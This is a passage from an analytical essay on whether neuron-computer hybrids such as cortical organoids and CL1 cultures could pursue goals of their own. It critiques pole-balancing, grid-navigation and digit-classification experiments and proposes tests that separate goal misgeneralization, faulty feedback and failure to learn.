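(The preprint prints the 7 outside the square, but only this form gives the rates it reports.) Each input neuron received about 1.1 pulses per second when the pole was upright. At a tilt of 16 degrees, which ended the attempt, one received 8.9 and the other 0.8. The software used the difference in firing between the two output neurons to set how hard it pushed the cart and in which direction.

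The organoid received no feedback while it was balancing the pole. After an attempt ended, the software checked whether the average of the last five attempts had fallen below the average of the last 20. If so, it sent a 300-millisecond train of pulses to other neurons, which Robbins and colleagues had set aside for training. In the adaptive condition, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose a pair of these neurons. It kept a value V for each option and updated it after every attempt:

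new V = V + 0.3 × (R − V) × E,

where R is how long the pole stayed up and E records how recently the software used that option. E increases by 1 when the option is chosen and shrinks to 30% of its size at each step. The chance of choosing an option is its share of the total value. Suppose two options start with V = 10, and the software tries the first. If R is then 30, the first option's value rises to 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 16, and its chance of being chosen next goes from 50% to 16/26, or about 62%.

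Robbins and colleagues ran the experiment in cycles, typically 15 minutes of training and 45 minutes of rest. They called a cycle proficient if the 90th percentile of the organoid's attempt durations was above 20.5 seconds. Their best random controller exceeded this threshold only 1% of the time.

| Training pulses | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 3 (2.3%) |
| Five neurons in random order | 68 | 3 (4.4%) |
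| Pair chosen by the algorithm, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 21 (22.8%) |
| Pair chosen by the algorithm in every cycle | 141 | 64 (45.4%) |

These figures are from the preprint, which used 16 organoids in 38 experiments. The published figures are almost the same. ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* gives 2.3% without training pulses, 4.4% with random ones and 46% with continuous adaptive training. The data that Robbins (2025) released with the final paper, in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, cover 19 organoids but the same total of 432 cycles.

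The main result is the large gap between adaptive and random training, but it is confounded. Random training stimulated five neurons in sequence while adaptive training stimulated two, so the conditions differed in the kind of pulse pattern as well as in how it was chosen. Randomly chosen pairs would have been a cleaner comparison. The rise from 22.8% to 45.4% is even less certain because it compares separate experiments. Performance also rose and fell over several hours. A single organoid could contribute up to 75 cycles, so a few good organoids may have supplied many of the successes.

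It is also unclear how much of the learning took place in the tissue. The algorithm measured success and recorded which pulses had preceded it. The only feedback the organoid received on whether an attempt was long or short was the presence or absence of a training pulse. The software was arguably searching for ways to push the tissue into a state that balances poles, which required the tissue to be changeable but not to value the outcome.

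The published study includes a drug experiment that bears on the hydrogel problem. Its abstract, in Neuroscience News' *Brain Organoids Learn to Solve Tasks*, reports that blocking AMPA and NMDA receptors, through which most excitatory synapses work, abolished the improvement. Performance recovered once the researchers washed the drugs out, according to Santa Cruz Works' *UC Santa Cruz Trains a Mini “Brain” to Play Cartpole*. A passive electrical effect should have survived the drugs, so the organoids were apparently doing something that a gel could not. But the drugs also cut the connection between the input and output neurons, so an organoid couldn't balance the pole even if it could still learn. The experiment therefore shows that the task needs working synapses, but not that the improvement came from changes in them. Blocking NMDA receptors can also lower a network's target firing rate,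 as the set-point experiments showed.

### Why did the organoids forget?

According to the published abstract, the organoids returned to baseline during the 45-minute rest and had to improve again in the next cycle. DishBrain had a similar limitation. Its cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session, and Kagan and colleagues found no robust learning from day to day.

Synaptic scaling, a form of homeostasis, is probably too slow to have undone the training. At the pace seen in the baclofen experiment, firing would recover by less than 2 percentage points in 45 minutes. In that experiment a drug had almost silenced the network, whereas the organoids received only a few short trains of pulses. Restoring average activity also wouldn't necessarily erase a trained skill.

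Simple decay is a better candidate. Some changes in synapses fade within seconds or minutes unless further processes make them permanent, and Robbins and colleagues suggest short-term strengthening of this kind as one possible mechanism. Spontaneous activity could also have overwritten the training, because neurons keep firing during a rest and their connections keep changing. Neither explanation requires the tissue to tend to return to its old state. But Ocio-Moliner and colleagues found that the effects of stimulation in a culture could last at least an hour, so rapid forgetting is not inevitable in neural tissue.

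Performance rose and fell over hours, and good cycles would not have clustered together if every rest had returned the organoid to exactly the same state. Robbins and colleagues infer that some network states make an organoid easier to train and that these states persist across rests. The organoid apparently remained ready to relearn the skill after losing it. The software may also have helped, because it tracked the values of the pulse patterns across an experiment's cycles and could retain information that the tissue lost.

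Reversibly blocking all spikes during the rest could separate these explanations. If the skill survived, ongoing activity had been erasing it, and if it faded anyway, decay would be the more likely cause. Homeostasis would more specifically predict that a measurable variable had moved away from its usual value during training and that the skill was lost as the variable recovered. David Haussler, one of the study's leaders, thinks that better retention will probably require more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several of the brain regions that animals use for learning. His view would treat forgetting as a missing ability. That is also the natural reading under the definitions used for CoinRun, because an organoid that has returned to baseline no longer has a skill to use for any goal.

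### "No goals to pursue"

In UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task*, the biologist Keith Hengen, who did not take part in the study, remarks that the tissue has "no body to sustain, no goals to pursue". His point is that cortical tissue can adapt to a task without the needs and reward chemistry that learning in animals usually involves. Chao and colleagues also noted the absence of drives, which they counted as an advantage of cultures. If this is right, the hypothesis of competing goals does not apply to the cultures, because they have no built-in goal to compete with the trained one.

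The remark is too strong if a goal is any state that a system returns to after a disturbance, because cultures do restore their activity and organoids may as well. It is more plausible if the system must act on its surroundings to reach that state. The pole-balancing data include an unplanned test of this. By the formulas above, the two input neurons together received about 2.2 pulses per second when the pole was upright and 9.7 when it was about to fall. Keeping the pole near vertical therefore kept stimulation low, so an organoid that learned to avoid stimulation would have been working towards the trainer's goal. But without training pulses, only 3 of 131 cycles were proficient.

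This result is limited evidence for two reasons. A fallen pole restarted close to vertical, so dropping it also reduced the stimulation. The pulse rates were also low for the spike-timing mechanism, which works best when pulses follow each other within tens of milliseconds. Still, a built-in tendency to avoid stimulation could have helped on this task, and it produced almost no success by itself. In both Pong and pole balancing, cultures and organoids improved reliably only when the experimenters added a training signal. Neither experiment recorded a trained network later using its skill for something else.

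## Where could competing objectives enter a neuron-computer hybrid?

In the pole-balancing experiment, an algorithm outside the tissue chose the training pulses, so some of the learning may have taken place in software. The same uncertainty applies to every hybrid, because software always connects the tissue to the task. A competing objective could come from the tissue, the software or the interaction between them.

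Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, describe a hybrid as a chain:

action = d(b(e(observation)))

The encoder e turns an observation into pulses, the tissue b responds with spikes, and the decoder d turns the spikes into an action. Feedback stimulation is meant to change b, and an outer optimizer searches for settings that make the whole chain score well. The study, by Cortical Labs (the company behind DishBrain) and the Honda Research Institute Europe, tested 1,296 encoder settings on 26 cultures of human neurons over about 4,000 hours.

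| Part | Its job in this study | What adjusts it, and towards what | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | turns the direction of food into a pulse rate | outer optimizer, towards a higher game score | between trials |
| Tissue | turns pulses into spikes | its own plasticity, towards no target that anyone has identified | milliseconds to days |
| Decoder | picks the action whose region is most active for its usual level | designers chose the rule; software re-measures the usual level | before each episode |
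| Feedback | sends ordered bursts after good moves and random pulses after bad ones | designers, following a theory of what neurons learn from | every few seconds, by a fixed rule |
| Outer optimizer | picks the encoder settings to try | designers, towards a higher average score across cultures | the whole study |

Only the tissue could have an objective that nobody chose, but the other parts affect whether anyone would notice it. The decoder, for example, compares each region's firing with its average over the 60 interactions before the episode. This correction is sensible, but it would largely cancel a slow return of firing to a set point, and so hide the kind of self-regulation that might compete with the task.

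At the settings the search selected, a trial of five episodes lasted roughly 23 to 38 minutes, while synaptic scaling takes a day or two. The search could therefore select an encoder setting that works by pushing the tissue far from its usual activity, and that setting could stop working once scaling takes effect.

### Searching for food on a grid

An agent on a 6 × 6 grid surrounded by a barrier could move forward, turn left or turn right. It had to reach food, which then reappeared elsewhere. A sensor detected whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. The encoder turned these three readings into pulse rates, for example 4, 22 and 40 pulses per second. All the pulses went to the centre of the chip, and the decoder read three regions at equal distances from it. To do well, the culture had to send activity to a different place for each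 pulse rate.

Zhou and colleagues first screened all 1,296 settings on 16 cultures, using 30-step games. They then ran 64 combinations of the most promising values four times each on ten other cultures. Five of these cultures played one episode of 150 steps, and the other five played five episodes of 30 steps with two-minute rests. Twelve settings, under 1% of the original 1,296, consistently beat the baselines.

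The best settings scored 3.6 times as much as a replay of a culture's spontaneous activity in the one-episode game, and 5.6 times as much in the five-episode game. The researchers also measured how often the action matched the sensor reading, which would be a third of the time by chance. The table gives the results for the five-episode game.

| Runs | Episode 1 | Episode 5 | Average change per episode |
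|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% by score | 39.3% | 52.8% | +3.3 points |
| Best 10% | 35.5% | 42.0% | +1.6 points |
| Worst 1% | 21.4% | 15.9% | −1.2 points |
| Best 1%, decoder regions shuffled | 32.1% | 29.4% | −0.7 points |
| Chip with liquid but no cells | 6.6% | 9.3% | +0.5 points |

The cells clearly mattered, because the chips without them stayed far below chance. The evidence for learning is weaker. In the best 1% of runs, agreement was between 33% and 39% for the first four episodes, and nearly all the improvement came in the fifth. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 14 runs with 28 scored moves each, so a few runs could make a large difference. Choosing runs by their score also raises their agreement, though it doesn't obviously explain a rise over time.

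### What did the feedback reward?

The feedback depended on a reward, which was 2 for reaching food, −0.2 for hitting the barrier, and otherwise the change in the strength of the smell. By the formula in the paper, the smell depends only on the distance to the food, so turning on the spot gives a reward of zero. The software delivered random pulses whenever the reward was zero or less. If this reading is right, the culture received this "bad" feedback even when it turned the right way. A learner that planned ahead could accept this in order to reach the food, but one that responded only to immediate feedback would learn only when to go forward.

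Zhou and colleagues report that the improvement came mainly from better use of the forward action. When they swapped the labels for left and right in the recordings of the best 1%, agreement still rose by 2.2 points per episode, about two-thirds of the original trend. A partial specification failure explains this pattern without any objective in the tissue, though an observer might have concluded that the tissue's objective was movement rather than food.

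The set-up also happens to put stimulation avoidance in conflict with the task, because good play often brought the culture more stimulation than bad play. Facing the food brought at least 22 pulses per second, while keeping it on the left brought only 4. A good move led to 40 feedback pulses per electrode. At the faster of the two winning speeds, a bad move led to an average of between 4 and 33.

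The best runs improved anyway, which is some evidence against a strong tendency to avoid stimulation. The worst runs declined, as they would if the tissue avoided stimulation, and Zhou and colleagues interpret this decline as real adaptation that was "non-task-aligned". But the decline could also have a simpler cause. If one region comes to dominate, the agent may go forward every time until it is stuck against the barrier, where it collects penalties and seldom faces the food. Such runs would end up in the worst 1% regardless of what the tissue was regulating. Checking whether the agents in the worst runs kept the food on their left would help to distinguish the two explanations.

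### How selection can hide the tissue

Suppose stimulated tissue tends to change in a particular way regardless of feedback, for instance by spreading its activity outwards from the electrodes. Under most encoder settings this would not improve the score, but under a few it would happen to move the agent towards the food. An optimizer that keeps those few settings will produce a hybrid that looks trained, even though the tissue would have changed in the same way without feedback.

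Something like this is possible here. In the runs that Zhou and colleagues illustrate, activity spread from the central electrodes into the decoding regions between the first and fifth episodes. The shuffled decoder shows that the spread had to reach the right regions, and the chips without cells show that it needed living tissue. But the study had no yoked control with living cells, so we can't tell whether the tissue adapted to feedback or changed in a way that any stimulation would have caused.

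The search could also have selected some settings by chance. Zhou and colleagues defined top performance in the first stage as beating 99% of the scores from simulated random spikes. About 13 of the 1,296 settings would have passed even if the cultures had been no better than random. Retesting on other cultures is the right way to guard against this, and the effect appeared there too.

Searching for settings by score leaves the same ambiguity as CoinRun's training levels. The search selects combinations of tissue and interface that do well under the test conditions, but a high score doesn't show whether the culture has adapted to the task or has a tendency of its own that coincides with it. If that tendency later changes, perhaps because the culture ages or its firing rate shifts, the score will fall and the engineers will probably search for new settings, which would hide the tendency again.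 Anyone studying the tissue's own objectives would therefore learn more from the rejected settings than from the selected ones.

### When the decoder does the learning

A trained decoder makes it even easier to overestimate the tissue's contribution. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) used one culture to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They shrank each image to 4 × 4 pixels and delivered it through 16 electrodes. In an open-loop phase, they recorded the culture's responses to known digits and used them to train a decoder. They then froze the decoder and sent the culture feedback after each answer, for 1,000 digits per session.

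The best session reached 95.6% accuracy with feedback, but the decoder had already reached 91.9% without it, so the tissue's adaptation can account for at most 3.7 points. Even that gain is uncertain, because this was the best of 55 sessions that used short bursts as the code.

| Code for the image | Decoder | Sessions | Before feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | time to first spike | 55 | 91.9% | 95.6% |
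| Pulse rate | spike counts | 3 | 85.9% | 62.1% |
| Pulse rate | time to first spike | 7 | 67.2% | 62.8% |
| Phase | spike counts | 2 | 72.7% | 52.5% |
| Time to first pulse | time to first spike | 1 | 67.8% | 51.0% |

With the other codes, accuracy fell once feedback began, in two cases almost to the 50% expected by chance. The feedback may have changed the culture's responses while the frozen decoder was still fitted to the old ones, which is a simpler explanation than the tissue resisting training. If so, any adaptation would hurt accuracy unless it happened to suit the decoder. The number of sessions also varied too much between codes for a fair comparison. With four digits instead of two, accuracy was 50.6%, where chance is 25%.

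Schottlender and colleagues adapted DishBrain's feedback, and their "reward" rests on an assumption about what neurons prefer. They rewarded correct answers with a short burst at 100 pulses per second, which they describe as predictable and closer to the rate at which neurons tend to operate. The "punishment" was 5 pulses per second for 4 seconds. But the untreated hippocampal cultures in the set-point experiments averaged 5.4 spikes per second, which is much closer to the punishment. Neurons do fire faster within bursts, so the assumption could still be right, although a slow pattern can also be predictable. The researchers did not test whether the culture would act to get one pattern or avoid the other, so "reward" and "punishment" may describe only what they intended.

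According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, the programmer Sean Cole paired neurons with a standard learning algorithm to play the shooting game, and the hybrid outperformed the algorithm alone. This suggests that the cells contributed something, but it doesn't show that they learned the game, because an algorithm can learn to exploit any component that responds consistently to its input. Replacing the neurons with a fixed random network would be a better comparison than removing them.

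### Do cultures learn from less data?

Cortical Labs' researchers argue that living neurons need less experience to learn than artificial ones. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) compared recordings from 24 DishBrain cultures with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms. A culture played about 69 rallies of Pong in a 20-minute session, so the researchers gave each algorithm 70. The cultures ended with the longest average rallies, and only their rallies lengthened significantly during the session. When the algorithms trained for tens of thousands of rallies, all three outperformed the cultures.

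The comparison put the algorithms at a less than obvious disadvantage. In one version, they received only the change in the ball's and paddle's positions between frames, which shows movement but not location. In the version closest to DishBrain, they received the ball's position without the paddle's, whereas the cultures' electrodes signalled the ball's height relative to the paddle. The algorithms in these two versions also had no hidden layers, which severely limits what they can compute. In the third version, they received images, but only as the difference between two frames.

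Zhou and colleagues similarly compared cultures on the grid with a deep Q-network (DQN), a program that uses an artificial neural network to estimate the value of each action. They tried about 9,500 settings for the DQN. With equal numbers of steps, the best cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the DQN in the one-episode game and 1.25 times as much in the five-episode game. The DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up, and with up to 1,000 episodes it reached about 75% of the maximum score.

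However, the DQN could learn from each experience only once, although such programs normally store and reuse their experiences. It also started from nothing in every run, while the cultures had been through earlier trials of the same game, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that effects may have carried over. An even simpler program might have beaten both, since with three sensor readings and three actions, a table of nine values could represent the choice. The researchers excluded such methods because they don't capture the learning dynamics of neural networks, which is reasonable for studying biology but weakens any claim about efficiency.

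If neuron cultures do learn from very little data, competing objectives would be a more pressing concern, because a learner that needs few examples must rely more on tendencies it already has. Those tendencies may not suit the trainer.

### The hardware in late 2026

Most of this work now runs on the CL1. The survey *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) calls it the first commercially available platform of its kind. The CL1 combines a culture on an electrode chip with pumps, temperature control and software. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives a list price of $35,000 and a lifetime of up to six months for the cells. TechSpot reports plans for 120 units in Melbourne and as many as 1,000 in Singapore.

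The National University of Singapore's medical school showed a first rack of 20 units on 6 August 2026. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports that the rack holds 16 million neurons, or 800,000 per unit, and Schottlender and colleagues also give about 800,000 for a CL1. Nexithon Technologies and TechSpot give about 200,000 per unit, which would make 4 million in the rack. The university's announcement (NUS Medicine, 2026) doesn't give a count. The lower figure is more likely, because Cortical Labs' protocol in the grid study put 200,000 neurons on each chip for mixed cultures, and TechSpot links the larger figures to coverage of DishBrain. But the Singapore team grows its own cells and may use a different number, and not all the cells placed on a chip survive.

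In October 2026, Cortical Labs presented HIVE, which connects 15 CL1 units. Edwards (2026), in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers*, reports that a DQN scored about 32% of the maximum on a grid navigation task, compared with about 40% for the best single unit, 70% when units decided together and 80% when groups of units specialised. The best single unit scored 1.25 times as much as the DQN, the same ratio as in the grid study, so this is probably the same comparison with a briefly trained DQN. With longer training, the DQN in that study reached about 75%.

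In a symbol-recognition test, connecting seven units raised accuracy from about 80% to 99%. Most of this gain could come from voting. If seven independent units are each right 80% of the time, a majority of them is right 96.7% of the time, even if the units never communicate. Cortical Labs says that specialisation emerged without explicit teaching, which would be more interesting, but the results are preliminary and the software that combines the units could be responsible for much of it. Voting also suppresses competing tendencies that differ between cultures, but not those that all the cultures share, such as responding less to rapid pulses.

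### The risk at present

In most reported failures, the hybrid either did not learn or did not retain what it had learned. Most encoder settings in the grid study did not lead to consistent learning, responses in other cultures faded, and the organoids lost their skill within 45 minutes. Some feedback was probably misspecified, as with the turns on the grid. The worst grid runs drifted away from the task, but nobody has shown that they drifted towards another objective. No one has yet reported the predicted case, in which a hybrid masters a task and then uses the skill to serve a drive in its tissue.

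The practical danger today is therefore very small. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes the technology as years or decades from challenging mainstream computing, and the tasks involve choosing among three actions on a grid or telling a zero from a one. Adding more units would not change this much, because the cultures would be separate and each would still be a weak learner with weak tendencies.

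Three other changes would matter more. The tissue would need to keep a skill for days, so that a competing objective could redirect it. The tissue would also need some control over a variable it regulates. For example, an engineer might one day make nutrients or a chemical reward depend on performance, which would give the tissue a drive resembling hunger. Finally, the hybrid would need to control something consequential with little supervision. Cortical Labs names humanoid robots and cybersecurity among its intended uses.

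For now, the more durable objective in a hybrid is the one in its software. A culture lasts at most about six months, but the encoder settings, the decoder and the score that the optimizer maximizes can outlast it. Zhou and colleagues found that their best settings also worked in cultures they had not used in the original search. If the score is a poor measure of what the trainer wants, replacing the neurons will not correct the score.

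## How could a test tell a competing goal from a failure to learn?

A hybrid may perform badly because its tissue pursued a goal of its own, because its feedback rewarded the wrong thing, or because it never learned the task. The cause determines whether it is worth replacing the tissue, correcting the score or training for longer. Experiments could distinguish these explanations, but the terms need to be defined first. A drive exists before training starts, so a learner that follows it may not have misgeneralized anything.

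### A wrong goal or a wrong reward?

AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes's theory of the brain supports calling the drive a wrong reward. In *Two subsystems*, part of the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes argues that more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, hippocampus and striatum, learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless at first and gradually become useful through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a largely hardwired "Steering Subsystem" that sends rewards to the learning part. When an animal is undernourished, for example, the Steering Subsystem starts rewarding the cortex for getting food.

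Another part of the series, *The technical alignment problem* (revised in 2026), uses this picture to classify failures by where they arise. If the innate drives reward something the designer did not intend, the specification is wrong. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the learned values, which estimate how much reward a plan will bring, do not match what the drives will reward.

By this standard, the learner that stops work in order to eat when its energy deficit reaches 3 has learned its values correctly, because eating brings it more reward. The fault is in the reward it was given. The reverse case is an animal that keeps working out of habit when it is full, which does not serve its own drive but may please its trainer.

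Byrnes has in mind a programmer who writes the steering system. But an animal trainer only chooses which events follow which actions, and the animal's own steering system turns those events into reward. This seems to strengthen the case for specification failure, since the trainer does not write the reward that the learner receives.

The Asterisk essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details", though it cites a 2023 finding that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put detailed instructions there. The essay also describes how reward can depend on learning in songbirds. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons then respond to how closely each note it sings matches that memory. Not all built-in behaviour works through reward. Byrnes notes that mice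 apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and connects directly to another for running away. If a pig's rooting works like this, it is an innate response that competes with the trained one, and neither "competing goal" nor "failure to learn" describes it well.

The behavioural definitions give a different answer for the hungry worker. It eats competently but scores poorly on the only reward the trainer gave, so by Langosco and colleagues' definition it has misgeneralized. An observer can apply this test without knowing anything about the learner's drives, which is an advantage with animals and tissue.

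A drive can also influence which goal a learner picks up from correct feedback. In one of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in the training reward favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from how the agent learned. Hunger might work similarly. If a light and the smell of food always mark the correct door, a hungry rat may learn to follow the smell. If the smell later leads it to an empty dish, the rat has misgeneralized on either reading.

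Both readings are defensible, and the choice between them mainly affects what to do next. The behavioural reading is better for noticing that a skilled learner has stopped serving its trainer, while Byrnes's is more useful for fixing the problem, because more varied training helped the CoinRun agent but would leave the hungry worker's drive unchanged.

| Case | What reward reached the learner? | What does it competently pursue? |
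|---|---|---|
| Hungry worker | trainer's reward plus relief from hunger: specification failure | food: goal misgeneralization |
| Unresponsive culture | unclear: specification failure only if less disturbance acts as a reward | nothing known: failure to learn |
| Organoid that forgets | training pulses chosen by software, with no known fault that explains the forgetting | nothing after the rest: loss of skill |

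On Byrnes's theory, the cultures and organoids in these experiments have no drives. Most are cortical or hippocampal tissue, which belongs to the learning part of the brain, so the laboratory's software has to act as the steering system. This fits Keith Hengen's remark that the pole-balancing organoids had no goals.

Tissue from a steering region would be a better place to look for a built-in goal. Chao and colleagues report that Mussa-Ivaldi and colleagues used a lamprey's brainstem to control a mobile robot. When the researchers changed the sensitivity of the sensors on one side, the tissue tended to compensate for the imbalance, and the robot's behaviour showed a lasting change, although nobody had given the tissue a goal or training stimulation.

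The unresponsive culture is hard to classify because the same cells would both produce the reward and learn from it. Byrnes warns that the two failures may not be distinct when the reward depends on what the learner is thinking as well as on what it does. A culture rewarded by a drop in its own activity would be an extreme example, since damping its responses would change both the reward and the learner.

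The organoid that forgets is harder to classify than it looks because of Shah and colleagues' capability condition. If it relearns pole balancing faster after its rest than it learned it the first time, it arguably still has the capability. To count as misgeneralizing, it would also have to pursue some other goal skilfully, and baseline performance gives no sign of that.

### Reading a goal from behaviour

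Researchers usually infer a learner's goal from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward function that best explains a record of behaviour, but many reward functions can fit the same record. Byrnes's most general example is a learner that values the reward signal itself, a goal consistent with any history of rewards. For the robot in Tokyo, "steer away from walls" and "make the pulses stop" would fit a successful run equally well.

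Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that there is a goal to find. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) developed the comparison between agent and device that Langosco and colleagues later built into their definition. It starts with even odds, then shifts them towards whichever description gave the observed path the higher probability.

The test used a grid containing four coloured balloons. A device chose each move by a fixed rule, based on its previous move and whatever was in front of it, and there are about 10¹⁴ such rules. An agent headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some chance of error at each step. The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so lower numbers mean a better fit, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

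| Path | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 if goals can change, 92.1 if not | depends on the assumption |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | probably a device |

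The wall-follower is the most relevant example for cultures. A rule such as "turn right at a wall" explains its path far better than saying it "wants to avoid walls", though Orseau and colleagues admit that the second description is tempting. The Tokyo robot's task was also to turn away from walls, so even its two successful runs would probably count as a device's behaviour. The improvement over time would still be evidence of learning, but the robot may have learned a reaction rather than learned to pursue a goal.

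Neither description fit the random path well, and "device" received a probability of 0.92 only because the agent description fit slightly worse. A noisy culture could easily produce the same result, so researchers should report how well each description fits as well as which one fits better. A learner whose goal changes with its internal state is also hard to classify. The hungry worker would look like a poor agent to an analyst who assumed a single fixed goal, but like a good one to an analyst who allowed the goal to switch or included the worker's energy deficit in the reward.

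Simple self-regulation is close to the worst case for this method. Orseau and colleagues discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a thermostat, which is "on the knife edge" because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A neuron that strengthens its synapses when its input falls poses much the same problem. The hybrid as a whole is no easier to test, since systems of several agents do not fit naturally into the scheme, as Langosco and colleagues point out.

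More varied behaviour would help, because a goal can stay simple while the rules that imitate it multiply. One version of the method gives a description that takes L bits a weight of 2^(−L). As an invented example, suppose that the rule for ending pulses in one particular way takes 10 bits, and so does the goal "end the pulses". The two are then equally plausible, which is why a single trained response can tell us so little about a goal. If a culture learned four unrelated ways to end the pulses, the rules might take 40 bits while the goal still took 10, which would favour the goal by 2³⁰, or about a billion to one. Orseau and colleagues worry that such comparisons leave out the complexity of an agent's planning, and suggest doubling the penalty on goals in one version. That would still favour the goal by about a million to one.

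### Five tests and their predictions

The table compares three explanations for a culture that does not do what its trainer wants. "Faulty feedback" means that the trainer's signals rewarded the unwanted behaviour. This happened when Sinapayen and colleagues' simulated networks met the criterion while the wrong group of neurons stayed active.

| Test | Competing goal | Faulty feedback | Failure to learn |
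|---|---|---|---|
| Push firing above and below its usual rate | choices shift in opposite directions | choices keep following the feedback | no skilled choice in either state |
| Add an easier way to end the pulses | culture uses it and stays responsive | same | culture does not learn to use it |
| Make the task conflict with the suspected goal | trained skill soon serves the other goal | unwanted behaviour was already earning good feedback | no skill directed at either goal |
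| Replay a learner's pulses to a second culture | only the culture in control improves | same | both change alike |
| Block plasticity during training | improvement disappears | same | performance stays poor |

Only the first and third tests can separate a competing goal from faulty feedback. The others show whether control and learning matter at all.

One test is to change the culture's internal state. Suppose a culture has learned to turn a robot left, and the researchers then arrange for right turns to bring extra excitatory pulses. If the culture acts to maintain its firing rate, it should turn right more often when a drug has lowered the rate, and less often when the rate is too high. Damage to the learned skill would not be expected to produce these opposite effects. For example, a culture that turns left 80% of the time at its normal rate might do so 40% of the time at a low rate and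 90% at a high one if it has a firing-rate goal, but 60% at both if the skill is damaged. Half the cultures should be trained with left and right swapped, in case the drug makes one side of the chip more active.

The baclofen experiment by Slomowitz and colleagues produced the three firing states this test needs. A culture acting to keep its firing rate stable should favour right turns while the drug suppresses its firing, return to its usual choices once the rate recovers, and avoid right turns when firing overshoots after the washout. Today's cultures would probably forget the task between stages, so researchers would have to retrain them before each one. The salt and devaluation experiments made this kind of change in animals, but Slomowitz, Styr and their colleagues changed the firing rate in cultures that had no task.

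One test would let the culture end the pulses either with the trained turn or with an easier pattern of firing that leaves the robot by the wall. Masumori and colleagues' theory holds that networks isolate only what they cannot control, so it predicts that responses should not fade if the culture can use the easier pattern. If the fading is ordinary adaptation, it should depend on the pulses that arrive, whether or not the culture has a way to end them. For a fair comparison, the two ways of ending the pulses would have to lead to similar numbers of pulses.

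A culture that used the new exit would have shown that the end of the pulses controls its behaviour, but not that its goal had misgeneralized, because the feedback would have rewarded both exits. The robot, Pong and pole-balancing experiments did not include this test. The nearest parallel in the animal experiments is the pigeons that moved most of their pecks to a harmless second key.

The closest equivalent to moving the coin is to change the stimulation the tissue receives from the task while leaving the trained skill usable. In the pole-balancing experiment, keeping the pole upright kept stimulation low. Researchers could reverse this by adding 15 pulses per second through a separate electrode whenever the pole was nearly upright. The signals about the pole's angle would stay the same, but balancing would now bring more stimulation than tilting. A short period without stimulation after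 each fall would prevent the pulses from resuming as soon as the pole was reset.

An organoid that avoided stimulation should then start dropping the pole, though it might need some experience of the new arrangement first, since tissue probably does not plan. If it learned to drop the pole in a controlled way much faster than an untrained organoid under the same conditions, it would be reusing its skill. Uncontrolled falls would only show that the extra pulses had disturbed it.

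DishBrain's silent condition came close to this test, because a miss ended the pulses. But misses ended the pulses from the start, so the cultures had no established skill to redirect. Yaron and colleagues describe a simulated network that learned to move an artificial animal into a target area and keep it there. They report that Bakkum and colleagues applied the same principles to living networks. A natural next step would be to move the target and record where the animal goes before the training signal corrects it.

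An experiment on mice that learned to control signals from their own cortex shows why that record is needed. *Real-time closed-loop feedback system for mouse mesoscale cortical signal and movement control* reports that performance passed 70% by the tenth session. When the researchers changed the rule on day 11 for 17 of the mice, their performance fell sharply and then recovered. The recovery shows that the mice could learn a new rule, but it provides little evidence about what they had been pursuing, because the reward itself had changed. In CoinRun, the reward stayed the same and only the coin moved.

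Tissue also keeps learning during the test, unlike the CoinRun agent. Shah and colleagues handled this problem in a simulated agent, rewarded for chopping trees, by treating everything it had experienced up to a given moment as its training. As the agent became skilled, it chopped down nearly all the trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to chop sustainably. Observing it only at the start and the end would have missed the failure. DishBrain's cultures reportedly changed within five minutes, so a similar failure in a culture could be visible only very briefly.

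A yoked control replays one culture's pulses to another, which separates the effect of controlling the pulses from the effect of receiving them. A single pair of cultures isn't enough, because the learner's pulses stop when it happens to be responsive, while its partner's stop at moments unrelated to the partner's own activity. Cultures also differ in how quickly they adapt. Researchers would need many pairs, and should swap the roles in a second session after a long rest.

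Existing controls did not replay a learner's exact sequence to another living culture. For example, Masumori and colleagues used random pauses, and le Feber and colleagues used periods of random stimulation.

A drug that blocked lasting synaptic changes but left ordinary signals intact would show whether an improvement depends on learning in the tissue. Giving it after training would also come close to freezing the culture, as researchers can freeze a software agent before moving the coin. The drugs in the pole-balancing experiment also blocked ordinary excitatory signals, so they could not isolate the effect of learning. Blocking only NMDA receptors would leave more of those signals intact, but it can lower the firing-rate set point, so an untrained culture should get the same drug for comparison.

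Kagan, Hartung, Smirnova and colleagues found both short- and long-term synaptic plasticity in human neural organoids after theta-burst stimulation, which consists of short, repeated bursts of pulses. Neural organoids can therefore undergo lasting change, even though the mouse organoids trained to balance a pole forgot what they had learned. But that training may not produce the same kind of change in mouse organoids.

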